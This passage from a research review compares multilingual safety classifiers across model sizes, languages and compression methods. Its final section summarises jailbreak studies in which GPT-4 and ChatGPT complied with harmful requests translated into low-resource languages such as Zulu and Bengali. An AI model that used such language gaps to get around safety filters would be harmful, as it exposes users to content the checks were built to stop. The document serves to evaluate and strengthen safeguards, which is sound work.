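On replies, the English score falls from 78.4 to 75.7 and the average for the other languages from 77.0 to 72.8, so the gap grows by only 1.5 points. The 4-billion-parameter version scores slightly higher than the 8-billion one in English and in the other languages, which suggests that size doesn't limit performance on this test above 4 billion parameters.

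The choice of languages is part of the explanation. The last column for PolyGuard covers only eight languages, none of them low-resource: Czech, Dutch, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Swedish and Thai. But the texts must matter too, because Arabic appears in both tests and loses 12.7 points on RTP-LX but 1.4 on PolyGuard replies.

PolyGuard requests are prompts, like the RTP-LX texts, but the middle row of the table shows that the loss on them is about as small as on PolyGuard replies. The origin of the text therefore seems to matter more than whether a user or a chatbot wrote it. Professional translators adapted the RTP-LX prompts to local references and dialects, whereas the machine translations in PolyGuard tend towards standard wording. A small model may classify standard Arabic well and still fail on Egyptian slang. If so, machine-translated benchmarks understate what users lose when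 an operator picks a small classifier.

Disputed labels could also hide the effect of model size on how well classifiers judge replies. Three annotators judged each item in a sample of PolyGuard's texts, and their agreement on what was harmful averaged only 0.46, where 1 is perfect. A better model has no advantage on items whose labels are wrong or arguable. All three sizes of Qwen3Guard score in the 70s on PolyGuard replies, both in English and in other languages, which fits this explanation.

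### The same pattern in PolyGuard and ShieldGemma

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), who built that benchmark, provide a second clean comparison in *PolyGuard*. They trained guards on two sizes of the same base model, Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, using the same 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. The table gives the guards' F1 scores on five outside tests. MultiJail is a set of harmful requests in several languages, including Swahili, and another safety classifier labelled each item.

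| Test | English, 7B | English, 0.5B | Other languages, 7B | Other languages, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 91.3 | 92.3 | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| MultiJail | 93.9 | 94.4 | 86.4 | 73.6 |
| Aegis, translated | 87.9 | 84.7 | 83.0 | 72.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.4 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| XSafety | 72.1 | 70.3 | 35.3 | 33.2 |

On the first two tests, the small version does slightly better than the large one in English and 12 to 13 points worse in the other languages. On Aegis, it scores about 10 points lower in the other languages and 3 points lower in English. The gap hardly widens on the last two tests. On XSafety, the large version already does so badly outside English that the small one could not score much lower. Kumar and colleagues ran each evaluation only once, so differences of a point or two mean little, but a 12-point difference on two separate tests is hard to attribute to noise.

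PolyGuard's small version has higher recall than the large one on two English sets of harmful text, by about 4 and 2 percentage points. Its recall is 2 points lower in Portuguese, 6 lower in Ukrainian and 9 lower on a set of Thai tweets, where it falls from 46% to 37%. PolyGuard was trained on Thai but not Ukrainian, so training on Thai did not prevent the loss there.

On a version of Aegis that switches between languages within a message, the small model loses 4.8 points, about half of what it loses on the fully translated version. The loss is probably smaller because the model can still recognize the English words in a mixed message.

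Making a classifier smaller can widen the gap even at larger sizes. On RTP-LX, ShieldGemma 9B scores 0.3 points lower than ShieldGemma 27B in English, 6.6 lower in the thirty other languages and 8.9 lower in Arabic. The drops are closer together on PolyGuard replies, at 2.6 points in English and 3.7 in the other languages. The same is true of Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma 27B is 45 times larger than Qwen3Guard 0.6B, but its gap between English and the other languages is almost the same, at 17.9 points, and its score is lower.

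### Recall at 8 billion and 1 billion parameters

In *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran two sizes each of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful requests. F1 usually combines misses with false alarms, but this set has no harmless requests that could cause false alarms, so recall can be calculated exactly from F1. The researchers translated the requests into five languages with Google Translate, and professional translators checked a tenth of the items.

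With no harmless items, a classifier can't raise false alarms, so its recall is exactly F1 / (200 − F1). For example, the smaller Llama Guard's F1 of 75.78 in Bengali gives a recall of 75.78 / 124.22, or 0.61, which means it caught 61 of the 100 requests. All the published scores convert to whole numbers of requests this way, as they should with 100 items.

| Requests caught out of 100 | English | French | Hindi | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali |
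|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 98 | 94 | 93 | 90 | 90 | 91 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98 | 88 | 88 | 85 | 82 | 61 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 83 | 82 | 79 | 87 | 78 | 74 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 52 | 48 | 44 | 45 | 43 | 35 |

Shrinking Llama Guard 3 does not increase the number of requests it misses in English, but in Bengali misses rise from 9 to 39. In the other four languages, misses rise by 5 to 8. With so few items, those increases could be partly chance, but the increase of 30 in Bengali could not.

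Meta's list of supported languages for Llama Guard 3, which *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) reproduces, includes Hindi and French but not Bengali. That may explain why performance drops so much more in Bengali than in Hindi, a related language. It can't be the whole reason, because performance drops far less in Chinese and Japanese, which aren't on the list either. The base model has probably seen much more Chinese and Japanese text than Bengali, and the larger version may have learned enough Bengali to classify it adequately without safety training in that language.

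ShieldGemma differs in that its 2-billion-parameter version misses nearly half of the requests in English, so its main problem is not specific to any language. But it catches 39 fewer requests in Bengali than the larger version does, compared with 31 fewer in English, so the gap between the two languages grows from 9 to 17.

SimpleSafetyTests can't show whether a model catches harmful requests only because it flags nearly everything. Chen and colleagues therefore also used translated versions of two sets that contain harmless messages, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat. For these they report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items. The smaller Llama Guard loses 7.0 and 7.5 points on the two sets in English, and 12.3 and 10.1 in Bengali. The gap between English and Bengali still widens, by about 5 and 3 points, but much less than it does in recall. The Hindi gap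 widens on one set and narrows slightly on the other.

On the same two sets, shrinking ShieldGemma narrows the gap because its English score falls more than its Bengali score. English drops by 19 to 20 points and Bengali by 14 to 17, which leaves the 2-billion-parameter version scoring between 53 and 58 in every language. Comparing only the gaps would make this look like an improvement, even though speakers of neither language are better protected.

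### Compressing Llama Guard to fit on a phone

Developers can also shrink a classifier by compressing an existing model. In 2024, Fedorov and colleagues made Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 this way from the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B. They reduced that model's size on a phone from about 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes in the following steps.

1. They pruned it, removing the parts that seemed to contribute least. They cut 4 of its 16 layers, choosing them by how little a layer's output differed from its input. Within the remaining layers they cut the number of internal units from 8,192 to 6,400, keeping those with the strongest average activity. This left about 1.1 billion parameters.
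2. They quantized the weights, storing each in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits allow only 16 values, so each group of 256 weights shares a scale, and every weight is rounded to one of 16 steps on it. If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, the step is 0.15 / 7.5 = 0.02, and a weight of 0.053 becomes 0.06. The team continued training with the rounding in place so that the model could adjust to it. They then rounded the table that converts tokens into numbers, which held 23% of the weights.
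3. They trimmed the output layer to the 20 tokens that the guard needs for its answers, reducing it from 263 million parameters to about 41,000.
4. They used distillation to recover lost quality, training the compressed model to match the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard assigned to each verdict. This added 1.3 points of F1 on their internal test.

Trimming the output layer should not affect any language, because the classifier gives its verdict in the same few tokens whatever language the user writes in. Pruning could affect languages that are rare in the training data, because the team averaged each unit's activity over that data, and a unit that matters only for a rare language could look dispensable.

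Fedorov and colleagues compared the result with the ordinary 1-billion and 8-billion versions on Meta's internal test. Each cell gives the F1 score and then the false-positive rate.

| Language | 8B | 1B | 1B-INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9 / 4.0% | 89.9 / 9.0% | 90.4 / 8.4% |
| French | 94.3 / 3.6% | 93.9 / 1.2% | 87.3 / 7.2% |
| German | 87.7 / 3.2% | 85.1 / 6.0% | 84.7 / 13.5% |
| Italian | 87.3 / 3.8% | 89.7 / 11.1% | 89.7 / 11.1% |
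| Spanish | 87.5 / 2.3% | 84.0 / 8.4% | 85.5 / 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 86.0 / 6.0% | 79.8 / 10.8% | 84.4 / 11.2% |
| Hindi | 87.1 / 5.0% | 81.5 / 8.8% | 78.2 / 10.4% |
| Vietnamese | 89.0 / 3.4% | 81.9 / 9.9% | 82.5 / 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 91.5 / 4.8% | 87.5 / 8.3% | 83.3 / 12.1% |

Shrinking the classifier from 8 billion to 1 billion parameters does not widen the gap here. English loses 4.0 F1 points and the eight other languages lose 3.4 on average, though Vietnamese loses 7.1 and Italian gains 2.4. Large amounts of text exist for all the tested languages, and Meta collected multilingual safety data for training. The result is still evidence against a general rule that smaller classifiers perform less equally across languages.

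Compression has a more uneven effect. F1 rises by 0.5 points in English and 4.6 in Portuguese, but falls by 6.6 in French, 4.2 in Indonesian and 3.3 in Hindi. The compressed model matches or beats the ordinary 1-billion version in four of the eight languages other than English. The paper's summary gives five, but its table shows four. Hindi's loss is consistent with compression harming languages with less data, but French loses twice as much despite having more data than almost any language except English.

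The pattern is clearer in the false-positive rates. Compression lowers the English rate from 9.0% to 8.4% but raises the average across the other eight languages from 8.1% to 10.9%. None of those eight improves, and the German rate more than doubles. In Vietnamese, F1 rises along with the false-positive rate, so the compressed model must also be catching more harmful messages. It seems to flag messages more readily in general, which can raise F1 despite the extra false positives.

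The team used distillation for the compressed model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pruning and rounding. Distillation may have made up for losses that the table would otherwise show. The table is still the right comparison for an operator choosing between the two finished models. It gives more information about harmless messages that the phone version would block than about harmful ones it would let through.

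### When size makes little difference

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Southeast Asia. *SEALGuard* (Shan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for English and nine other languages: Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The team adapted 7-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of SeaLLM, a chatbot model for the region, using low-rank adaptation, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They also tested both versions without adaptation.

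| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, adapted | 97.2% | 98.9% | 98.1 |
| 1.5B, adapted | 96.5% | 98.2% | 97.3 |
| 7B, not adapted | 15.1% | 89.5% | 25.8 |
| 1.5B, not adapted | 18.5% | 60.1% | 28.3 |

Training a model for the task adds about 70 points, while using the larger size adds less than one. A small model trained for the task is therefore far better than a larger one that isn't. The training used only 14,800 examples, or about 1,480 per language.

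Shan and colleagues do not report the small model's scores by language, but the averages limit how large a loss in one language could be hidden. The ten languages have equal numbers of prompts, and average recall drops by 0.7 percentage points. If the whole loss fell on one language and the other nine stayed the same, recall in that language would drop by about 7 points. That would matter to its speakers, but it is much less than Bengali's 30-point loss with Llama Guard.

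The test was probably too easy to separate the two sizes, though. Both score near 100%, which leaves the larger one little room to do better. The harmless prompts all come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones come from safety datasets. The training examples come from the same collections, so a model could learn to tell the collections apart without learning much about harm. Google Translate produced all the non-English versions. SEALGuard supports the claim that direct training in a language reduces the need for size, but it doesn't show how far this holds for messages people actually write.

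The results that Shan and colleagues report for Llama Guard 3 need even more caution. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 59% of harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other languages, while the 1-billion version caught 45% in both. Of the prompts that the smaller model flagged, 36% were harmful, the same share as in the whole test set. Its flags were therefore no better than random, and it must have flagged about 45% of the harmless prompts too. This makes its equal rates poor evidence of how size affects the gap. The results are also so far from the same model's results on Meta's test and on SimpleSafetyTests that a fault in the set-up seems likely.

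*SingGuard-NSFA*, from a team at Ant Group, makes a broader comparison, testing four sizes of classifier in 133 languages after training them all on the same data. F1 on user requests rises only from 94.9 at 0.8 billion parameters to 97.0 at 9 billion, and recall from 97.0% to 98.6%. On prompts adapted from five outside datasets, the range is slightly wider, from 88.6 to 91.3. These scores are averages over all the languages, so the losses could be larger in some of them. The classifiers look for attacks on AI agents, such as attempts to steal passwords or run malicious code, rather than harmful content in general. Such attacks often contain commands and file names that look the same in any language, which may make them easier for a small model to recognize.

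Other model families also give reason to doubt that making a classifier smaller widens the gap. The 4-, 8- and 12-billion-parameter versions of *SEA-Guard* (2026) score almost the same in English, Tamil and Burmese, and some of the larger models in UbuntuGuard do worse in African languages than smaller models from the same family. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested guards for AI agents and found that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model changed more verdicts after translation than either the 4-billion or the 27-billion version.

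These results are compatible with the widening gap in Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard if size matters most when a classifier has to rely on what its base model already knows. Qwen3Guard was trained on few or no safety examples for many of its 119 languages and dialects, whereas SEALGuard was trained on some for every language in its test. But the different results could also come from the tests, since RTP-LX is harder than SEALGuard's. Training two sizes of a classifier with and without examples in a given language, then comparing them on natively written messages, would separate the two explanations, but nobody has yet done this.

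### How few low-resource languages the comparisons include

Almost none of this evidence concerns the languages with the least data. Shrinking Llama Guard 3 widened the gap with English most in Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers and belongs to class 3 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme, the middle of the range. Hindi and Arabic are in higher classes. RTP-LX and MultiJail include Swahili, but its scores are reported only as part of an average. SEALGuard's test includes Khmer and Lao, but without separate scores for the small model.

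Burmese is the main exception. *SEA-Guard* reports it separately, with an F1 of 77.0 at 4 billion parameters and 78.0 at 12 billion. The small difference is reassuring, but it comes from one language and one well-trained guard. Four billion parameters is also the top of the small range, and Qwen3Guard's sharpest losses came below that size. For languages such as Amharic, Hausa or Yoruba, there is no published comparison of a content classifier at 1 billion parameters with a larger version of itself. The Qwen Team have presumably already run all three sizes of their guard on Swahili, so publishing those scores separately would be an easy start.

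## Why would limited capacity hurt some languages more?

The usual explanation is capacity dilution, in which each language added to a model of fixed size leaves less capacity for the others. Experiments support this, but the loss in performance from adding languages is fairly small and depends on how developers train the model. The uneven losses probably have more to do with transfer between languages. For languages with little training text, a model relies on what it has learned from other languages, and small models transfer less of that knowledge. Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks such as predicting text, translating and finding names, so it bears only indirectly on moderation.

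### The XLM-R experiments

Machine translation researchers had already described capacity dilution. In 2019, *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, the paper that introduced XLM-R, tested for it in general-purpose encoders. The paper compared encoders of the same size, trained on Wikipedia text in 7 to 100 languages. The training data always included the same seven languages, with Swahili and Urdu as the low-resource examples. Each encoder was tested on XNLI, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

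Going from 7 to 15 languages raised accuracy, especially in Swahili and Urdu, because the encoder could reuse what it learned from the added languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages. Overall accuracy dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. The team called this trade-off the "curse of multilinguality".

To test whether a larger model would avoid this loss, the researchers widened the encoder as they added languages, from 768 internal units for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language encoder performed as well as the 7-language one. The 100-language encoder recovered only part of its loss, and the researchers attributed the rest to its vocabulary, which they had kept the same size.

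Developers also influence which languages get the capacity. XLM-R's developers sampled each language in proportion to its amount of text raised to a power. With a power of 1, a language with a thousandth of English's text would appear a thousandth as often as English. With the 0.3 they chose, it appears about an eighth as often. Higher powers improved results in English and French and worsened them in Swahili and Urdu. Some of the inequality between languages in a small model therefore results from a sampling choice made before anyone trains a safety classifier on top of it.

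### Vocabulary and fragmented words

A model can read only the tokens in its vocabulary. If a language has few tokens of its own, the model splits its words into short pieces and must infer meaning from the fragments. In the XLM-R experiments, the vocabulary was enlarged from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and the rest of the encoder was narrowed to keep the total number of parameters constant. Average accuracy on XNLI rose by 2.8%, so those parameters were more useful in the vocabulary than elsewhere.

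A large vocabulary takes up much of a small model because every token needs its own row of numbers. The smaller XLM-R has 250,000 tokens with 768 numbers each, so its vocabulary uses 192 million of its 270 million parameters, or about 71%. The share in the larger version is 47%. Because Bansal and Mishra built their classifier, CREST, on these encoders, its smaller version has fewer than 90 million parameters outside the vocabulary.

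Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, looked for the effects of fragmentation in 24 encoders, 4 multilingual and the rest trained only on English or only on Spanish. They used pairs of sentences containing an ambiguous word, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and compared each encoder's internal representations with human ratings of how related the two meanings were. Moderation requires similar distinctions, such as between shooting a film and shooting a person.

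After allowing for model size, the multilingual encoders explained about 16 percentage points less of the variation in the human ratings than monolingual ones. They also split the ambiguous words into more tokens, which was associated with worse performance. Their representations were more crowded together, and in Spanish they gave less attention to the word that settles the ambiguous word's meaning. Once Trott and Rivière included all three measures in their statistical model, knowing whether an encoder was multilingual added nothing.

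This evidence shows only an association, and contrary to the prediction, more attention to the deciding word went with worse performance. English and Spanish have far more tokens in most vocabularies than Amharic or Yoruba, so the penalty may well be larger in Amharic and Yoruba, but this study can't show that.

### A formula for size, data and languages

The most extensive measurements come from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, who ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. To study the curse of multilinguality they trained models on mixtures of up to 50 languages, with equal amounts of text from each, and fitted this formula:

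L = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss in one language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text in that language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and A and B are constants. The middle term is the loss added by limited capacity, and the last term is the loss added by limited data.

The exponents α and β set how quickly the errors from limited capacity and limited data shrink as the model and its data grow. The exponent φ sets how much each added language raises the error from limited capacity. Its fitted value is positive (0.11), so each added language leaves less capacity for the others. The exponent ψ does the same for the error from limited data. Its value is negative (−0.04), which means that each language needs slightly less text of its own as others are added, because some knowledge transfers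 between them.

Suppose a developer wants to serve r times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them. The capacity term stays the same if (rK)^φ / N′^α equals K^φ / N^α, where N′ is the new model size, so N′ / N = r^(φ/α). For four times as many languages, Longpre and colleagues calculate that the model would have to be 1.4 times as large, which implies a φ/α of about 0.24 and an α of about 0.45. The total training text would have to grow to 2.74 times its original size, leaving 32% less per language. For ten times as many languages, the same exponents give a model about 1.75 times as large.

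By this formula, dilution across languages is a modest problem compared with small model size. Quadrupling the number of languages in a model of fixed size raises the capacity term by a factor of 4^0.11, or about 16%. Shrinking a model from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters, the largest and smallest sizes of Qwen3Guard, roughly triples that term.

The formula is less reliable for languages with little text because it ignores the effect of repeating the same text. The ATLAS dataset has only 770 million tokens of Swahili, against 2.8 trillion of English. Only the 50-language mixture includes Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba. The smaller mixtures consist of languages such as German, Hindi and Vietnamese.

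The formula also doesn't settle whether limited capacity hurts some languages more. A smaller N raises the capacity term for every language in the model, and when Longpre and colleagues fitted the formula to eight languages separately, they got similar exponents. On its own, then, the formula predicts that shrinking a model adds a similar amount of loss in every language. That could still produce unequal numbers of errors, because the same rise in loss will change more verdicts in a language whose verdicts are already close to the threshold. The same experiments also give a more direct reason to expect unequal harm.

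### Transfer between languages

Longpre and colleagues measured how much training on one language helps a model learn another. They trained a model on 42 billion tokens of a single language, then counted how many tokens it took for a model trained half on that language and half on a second one to reach the same loss. The score is 0 if it took exactly twice as many tokens in total, meaning the second language neither helped nor hurt. The score is positive if it took fewer and negative if it took more.

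Languages that share a writing system tend to interfere with each other slightly, but less than languages in different scripts do. Their average score was −0.23, compared with −0.39 for different scripts. Sharing a language family also helped, though less. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto scored clearly below zero with every other language in the study.

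The Urdu and Pashto scores are estimates, because the team measured transfer directly only among ten widely written languages. It predicted the other scores from how further training on one language changed the loss in another. In the earlier XLM-R experiments, Urdu and Swahili gained on average from a moderate number of extra languages, but their results were not reported separately, so Urdu could have gained little or nothing.

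Transfer between languages also improved with model size. In larger models, language pairs that helped each other did so slightly more, and pairs that interfered in small models interfered much less. This is a plausible explanation for the widening gap. English has enough text to do well without transfer, so it loses little when transfer weakens, while a language that relies on transfer for most of its performance loses much more. This explanation is still an inference, because the pairs used to study model size included only well-resourced languages.

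Qwen3Guard's scores loosely fit this pattern. Among the non-English languages that the Qwen Team reports individually, those written in the Latin script lose 4.9 points of F1 on average between the largest and smallest versions, and the others lose 7.5. Arabic and Korean account for most of the difference, while Chinese and Japanese lose less than Indonesian, which uses the Latin script.

### Is there too little room?

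Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* that, in one sense, a model has plenty of room for different languages, although the idea that they compete for room suggests that a model of a given size can hold only so many. They studied how long an embedding, the list of numbers in which a model encodes a word or text, has to be.

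Under one definition, a perfect multilingual embedding meets two conditions. First, concepts must have the same order of similarity in every language, so if "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in English, the same must hold in German. Second, a concept must be closer to its translation than to any other concept, so "Hund" must be closer to "dog" than to "cat". Different words must also be far enough apart to distinguish.

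The proof builds such an embedding. It takes a good list of numbers z for each concept and appends a short list u that marks the language. With suitable scaling, the similarity between concept c in language l and concept d in language m is

(z_c · z_d + u_l · u_m) / (1 + r²)

where r is the length of the language marker, treated as an arrow in space. Within one language, the second part of the sum is the same for every pair of concepts and can't change their order. Across languages, the markers only have to be similar enough that the difference between two languages never outweighs the difference between two concepts. The number of distinguishable markers that satisfy this grows exponentially with the length of the list, so the length has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra numbers are enough for 7,000 languages. The smaller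 XLM-R uses 768 in all.

The theorem rules out one version of the capacity argument, that embeddings run out of space as languages are added. It does not show that a small model can learn an embedding with enough space, or store the vocabulary and grammar needed to produce it from text in 7,000 languages. It also assumes that every language has the same concepts, which Bafna and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. This simplification is serious for moderation. For example, the question about the Thai monarchy in RTP-LX is sensitive because of local law, and a classifier can't transfer that knowledge from English.

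Bafna and colleagues tested for the curse of multilinguality by training small four-layer encoders on up to 100 languages in eight set-ups. The set-ups varied in whether the total amount of text grew with the number of languages, whether each language got an equal share, and whether the tests covered all the languages or a fixed group of ten. In four set-ups, every measure of embedding quality got worse as the researchers added languages. In the other four, where the tested languages generally kept plenty of training text, at least one measure held steady or improved. The encoder's size never changed, so a shortage of text per language must explain much of the decline.

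Rahbar (2026) came to a different conclusion in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*. Lexical normalization turns informal spellings into standard ones, for example "tmrw" into "tomorrow". It is closer to moderation than most tasks in this field, because users' messages contain many such spellings. Rahbar trained one very small model, with 1.49 million parameters, on 1 to 12 languages and language mixtures, in 390 runs.

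The score was the share of possible corrections that the model achieved, minus the errors it introduced. The average over ten of the twelve languages peaked at 0.316 with two languages and fell to 0.191 with twelve, a drop of 40%. English fell from 0.384 on its own to 0.088. In these runs the total data grew with each added language, so no language lost any examples. When Rahbar held the total fixed instead, the drop was 52%, so adding data reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

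Spanish and Italian showed the opposite pattern. The model introduced more errors than it corrected in both, but it did least badly when trained with eight or ten languages. Their datasets contain the fewest words that need correcting, about 550 and 920 respectively, so data from other languages could help them most.

Rahbar attributes the decline to "capacity" in a broad sense, since the experiment cannot separate the effect of fewer parameters per language from that of less training per language. Less training could matter a great deal, because every run was limited to 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, or about 2 million tokens in all. That allows 58 passes through the English data alone but only about 7 through the data for all twelve languages, so some of the drop may come from stopping too early. This would also make the result consistent with that of Bafna and colleagues, whose encoders held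 up better when the tested languages kept their training text.

### Pruning and quantization

Researchers can also study limited capacity by compressing a trained model, removing parts of it to see which languages it then handles worse. Many models are compressed to run on phones. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021), in *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, point out that speakers of languages with little data often live where computing power is scarce and mobile data is expensive, so they are the most likely to get a compressed model.

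Researchers trained separate models to translate from English into Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and German, then pruned them by removing the weights closest to zero. With up to 80% of the weights removed, the models kept at least 95% of their score. Pruning did more damage on a random sample of sentences than on a test of common sentences. Competition between languages can't explain this difference, because each model had only one target language. Pruning seems to first remove what a model has memorized about rare cases, and in a model shared by many languages, most of what the model has learned about a low-resource language is rare.

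Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*, trained a single multilingual encoder with 177 million parameters to find the names of people, places and organizations in 40 languages, and pruned it during training. Each language had between 100 and 20,000 training sentences. Moderate pruning, which removed 50–70% of the weights outside the vocabulary, slightly improved results in 26 of the 40 languages, including Yoruba, Burmese and Javanese, the three with only 100 sentences each. Heavier pruning, up to 98%, worsened results instead, most of all in the languages with the least training data.

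Moderate pruning probably helps because a full-sized model memorizes a small training set, and pruning limits this. When Ogueji and colleagues replaced the names in the test with others of the same kind, the unpruned model did very badly and the pruned ones did much better. The benefit disappeared when they also pruned the vocabulary's weights, even though scores on the ordinary test hardly changed. A developer who pruned a classifier's vocabulary and checked it only on a familiar test could miss similar damage. This dataset's labels were generated automatically, so small differences between languages may be unreliable.

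Quantization, the rounding of weights to fewer bits, can also affect languages unequally. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, compressed four chatbot models with 8 to 103 billion parameters. Storing weights in 8 bits did almost no harm. With the simplest 4-bit method, the 103-billion-parameter model's performance fell by 0.7% in languages written in the Latin script and 1.9% in the others. Performance also tended to fall more in languages with less text online.

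Smaller models were more sensitive overall, but the gap between languages was not clearly wider. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.0% in Latin-script languages and 3.7% in the others. That difference is smaller than the largest model's, but the two models were measured on different sets of tests.

Compression looked more harmful in human ratings than in automatic tests. In Japanese, a 4-bit version of the largest model scored 1.7% lower than the original on the tests, but raters preferred its answers to the original's in only about 42% of comparisons, which is 16% below an even split. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. In the raters' comparisons on difficult prompts, the average loss was no larger for non-Latin scripts, at 10.3% in Japanese and Korean and 10.6% in French and Spanish.

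These results help explain why compressing Llama Guard for phones had uneven effects. Fedorov and colleagues pruned only about a quarter of the parameters, well below the level at which Ogueji and colleagues found harm. But Fedorov's team removed whole layers and units, which is cruder than removing single weights. Storing the remaining parameters in 4 bits was probably the riskier step for such a small model. However, none of the three compression studies tested a classifier of harmful content, and the quantization study included no low-resource language.

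### Scarce safety data as a rival explanation

A classifier might do badly in a language simply because it has seen few examples of harmful messages in it. This is plausible for Qwen3Guard, because almost half of its training data is in Chinese or English. The 106 languages and dialects outside the thirteen largest probably make up 4.64% of the data, or about 55,000 examples. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives their share as 5.64%, but its separate shares for prompts and replies add up to 4.64%, which is also what remains after subtracting the shares of the thirteen largest languages.

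Korean already counted against this explanation, because it has more safety data than French but loses more in the smallest model. Across all ten languages with their own scores on RTP-LX, the rank correlation between share of data and loss is only 0.05, where −1 would mean that more data always went with a smaller loss. This is a weak test, because each of the ten has at least 2.7% of the data, or about 32,000 examples, so it can't show whether data matters for languages with only a few hundred. Many of the thirty other languages have that few, and the average loss across all thirty is larger than the loss for any of the ten except Arabic.

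The smaller and larger versions of Qwen3Guard learned from the same safety examples, so a shortage of examples cannot by itself explain why the gap between languages is wider in the smaller one. Either the number of parameters or the way the Qwen Team trained the underlying models must also contribute.

The comparison cannot show that data is unimportant. Suppose the large version needs 500 examples to learn to recognize threats in a language, and the small version needs 5,000. With 1,000 examples, only the large version succeeds, but with 10,000 both do, and size no longer matters. Small size and scarce data would then cause the wider gap together, and either a larger model or more data would close it. SEALGuard's two sizes were trained on every language in its test and scored nearly the same, as this account predicts, though the test was easy.

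The comparison also can't show that dilution is at work, because both sizes of classifier serve the same number of languages. A small classifier trained only for Bengali might do just as badly. To test for dilution, a developer would have to keep the size fixed and train the classifier for 5, 20 and 100 languages, with the same number of examples and passes through the data for each language. If dilution is the main problem, an operator in Kenya, for example, should be able to protect users better with a small classifier for Swahili, English and a few neighbouring languages than with one for a hundred. If the problem is weak knowledge of Swahili in the underlying model, dropping the other languages from the safety training would help little.

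## What do jailbreak studies in other languages show?

Most jailbreak studies test whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request, not whether a separate safety classifier flags it. Many chatbots comply with harmful requests more often in low-resource languages, but some do so most often in English. The best-known figures come from models that companies have since replaced.

These studies are indirect evidence about classifiers, because a chatbot has to recognize the harm and then write a refusal, while a classifier only has to recognize it. They do measure how often each chatbot fails to refuse harmful requests in each language, leaving its classifier to catch them.

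### The findings from 2023

For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, a team at Brown University machine-translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4, and judged by hand whether it complied, refused or gave an unclear answer. The table shows some of the results.

| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
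| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

The paper's most quoted figure, a 79% success rate, is the share of requests that GPT-4 complied with in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the last four in the table). The highest rate in any single language was 53%, in Zulu.

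GPT-4 complied with harmful requests less often in Hmong and Guarani than in Zulu because it often just named the language or translated the request into English, not because it refused more. Its poor language skills gave some accidental protection, which a chatbot could lose as it gets better at Hmong.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. These are the shares of unsafe answers when the team sent the prompts without any added jailbreak text:

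| Languages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | 14.9% | 10.2% |

The steady rise for ChatGPT depends on Bengali, where 28.3% of answers were unsafe. Swahili and Javanese average about 8%, lower than Arabic, Korean and Thai. Bengali is also mid-resource rather than low-resource in Joshi and colleagues' scheme. In this test, the amount of text available in a language predicted ChatGPT's behavior poorly.

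Another test set from the same year, XSafety, has 2,800 prompts on 14 safety issues in each of ten widely spoken languages. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) used it to test four chatbots in *All Languages Matter*. On average, 8.0% of answers were unsafe in English, 14% to 17% in Spanish, French, German, Russian and Chinese, and 47.0% in Bengali. Vicuna's rate of 82% raised the Bengali average, but ChatGPT's rate also rose from 1.0% in English to 37.4% in Bengali. ChatGPT graded most of the answers, and people who checked a sample found 88.5% of its grades correct. Differences of a few points are unreliable at that accuracy, but the gap between English and Bengali is too large to dismiss.

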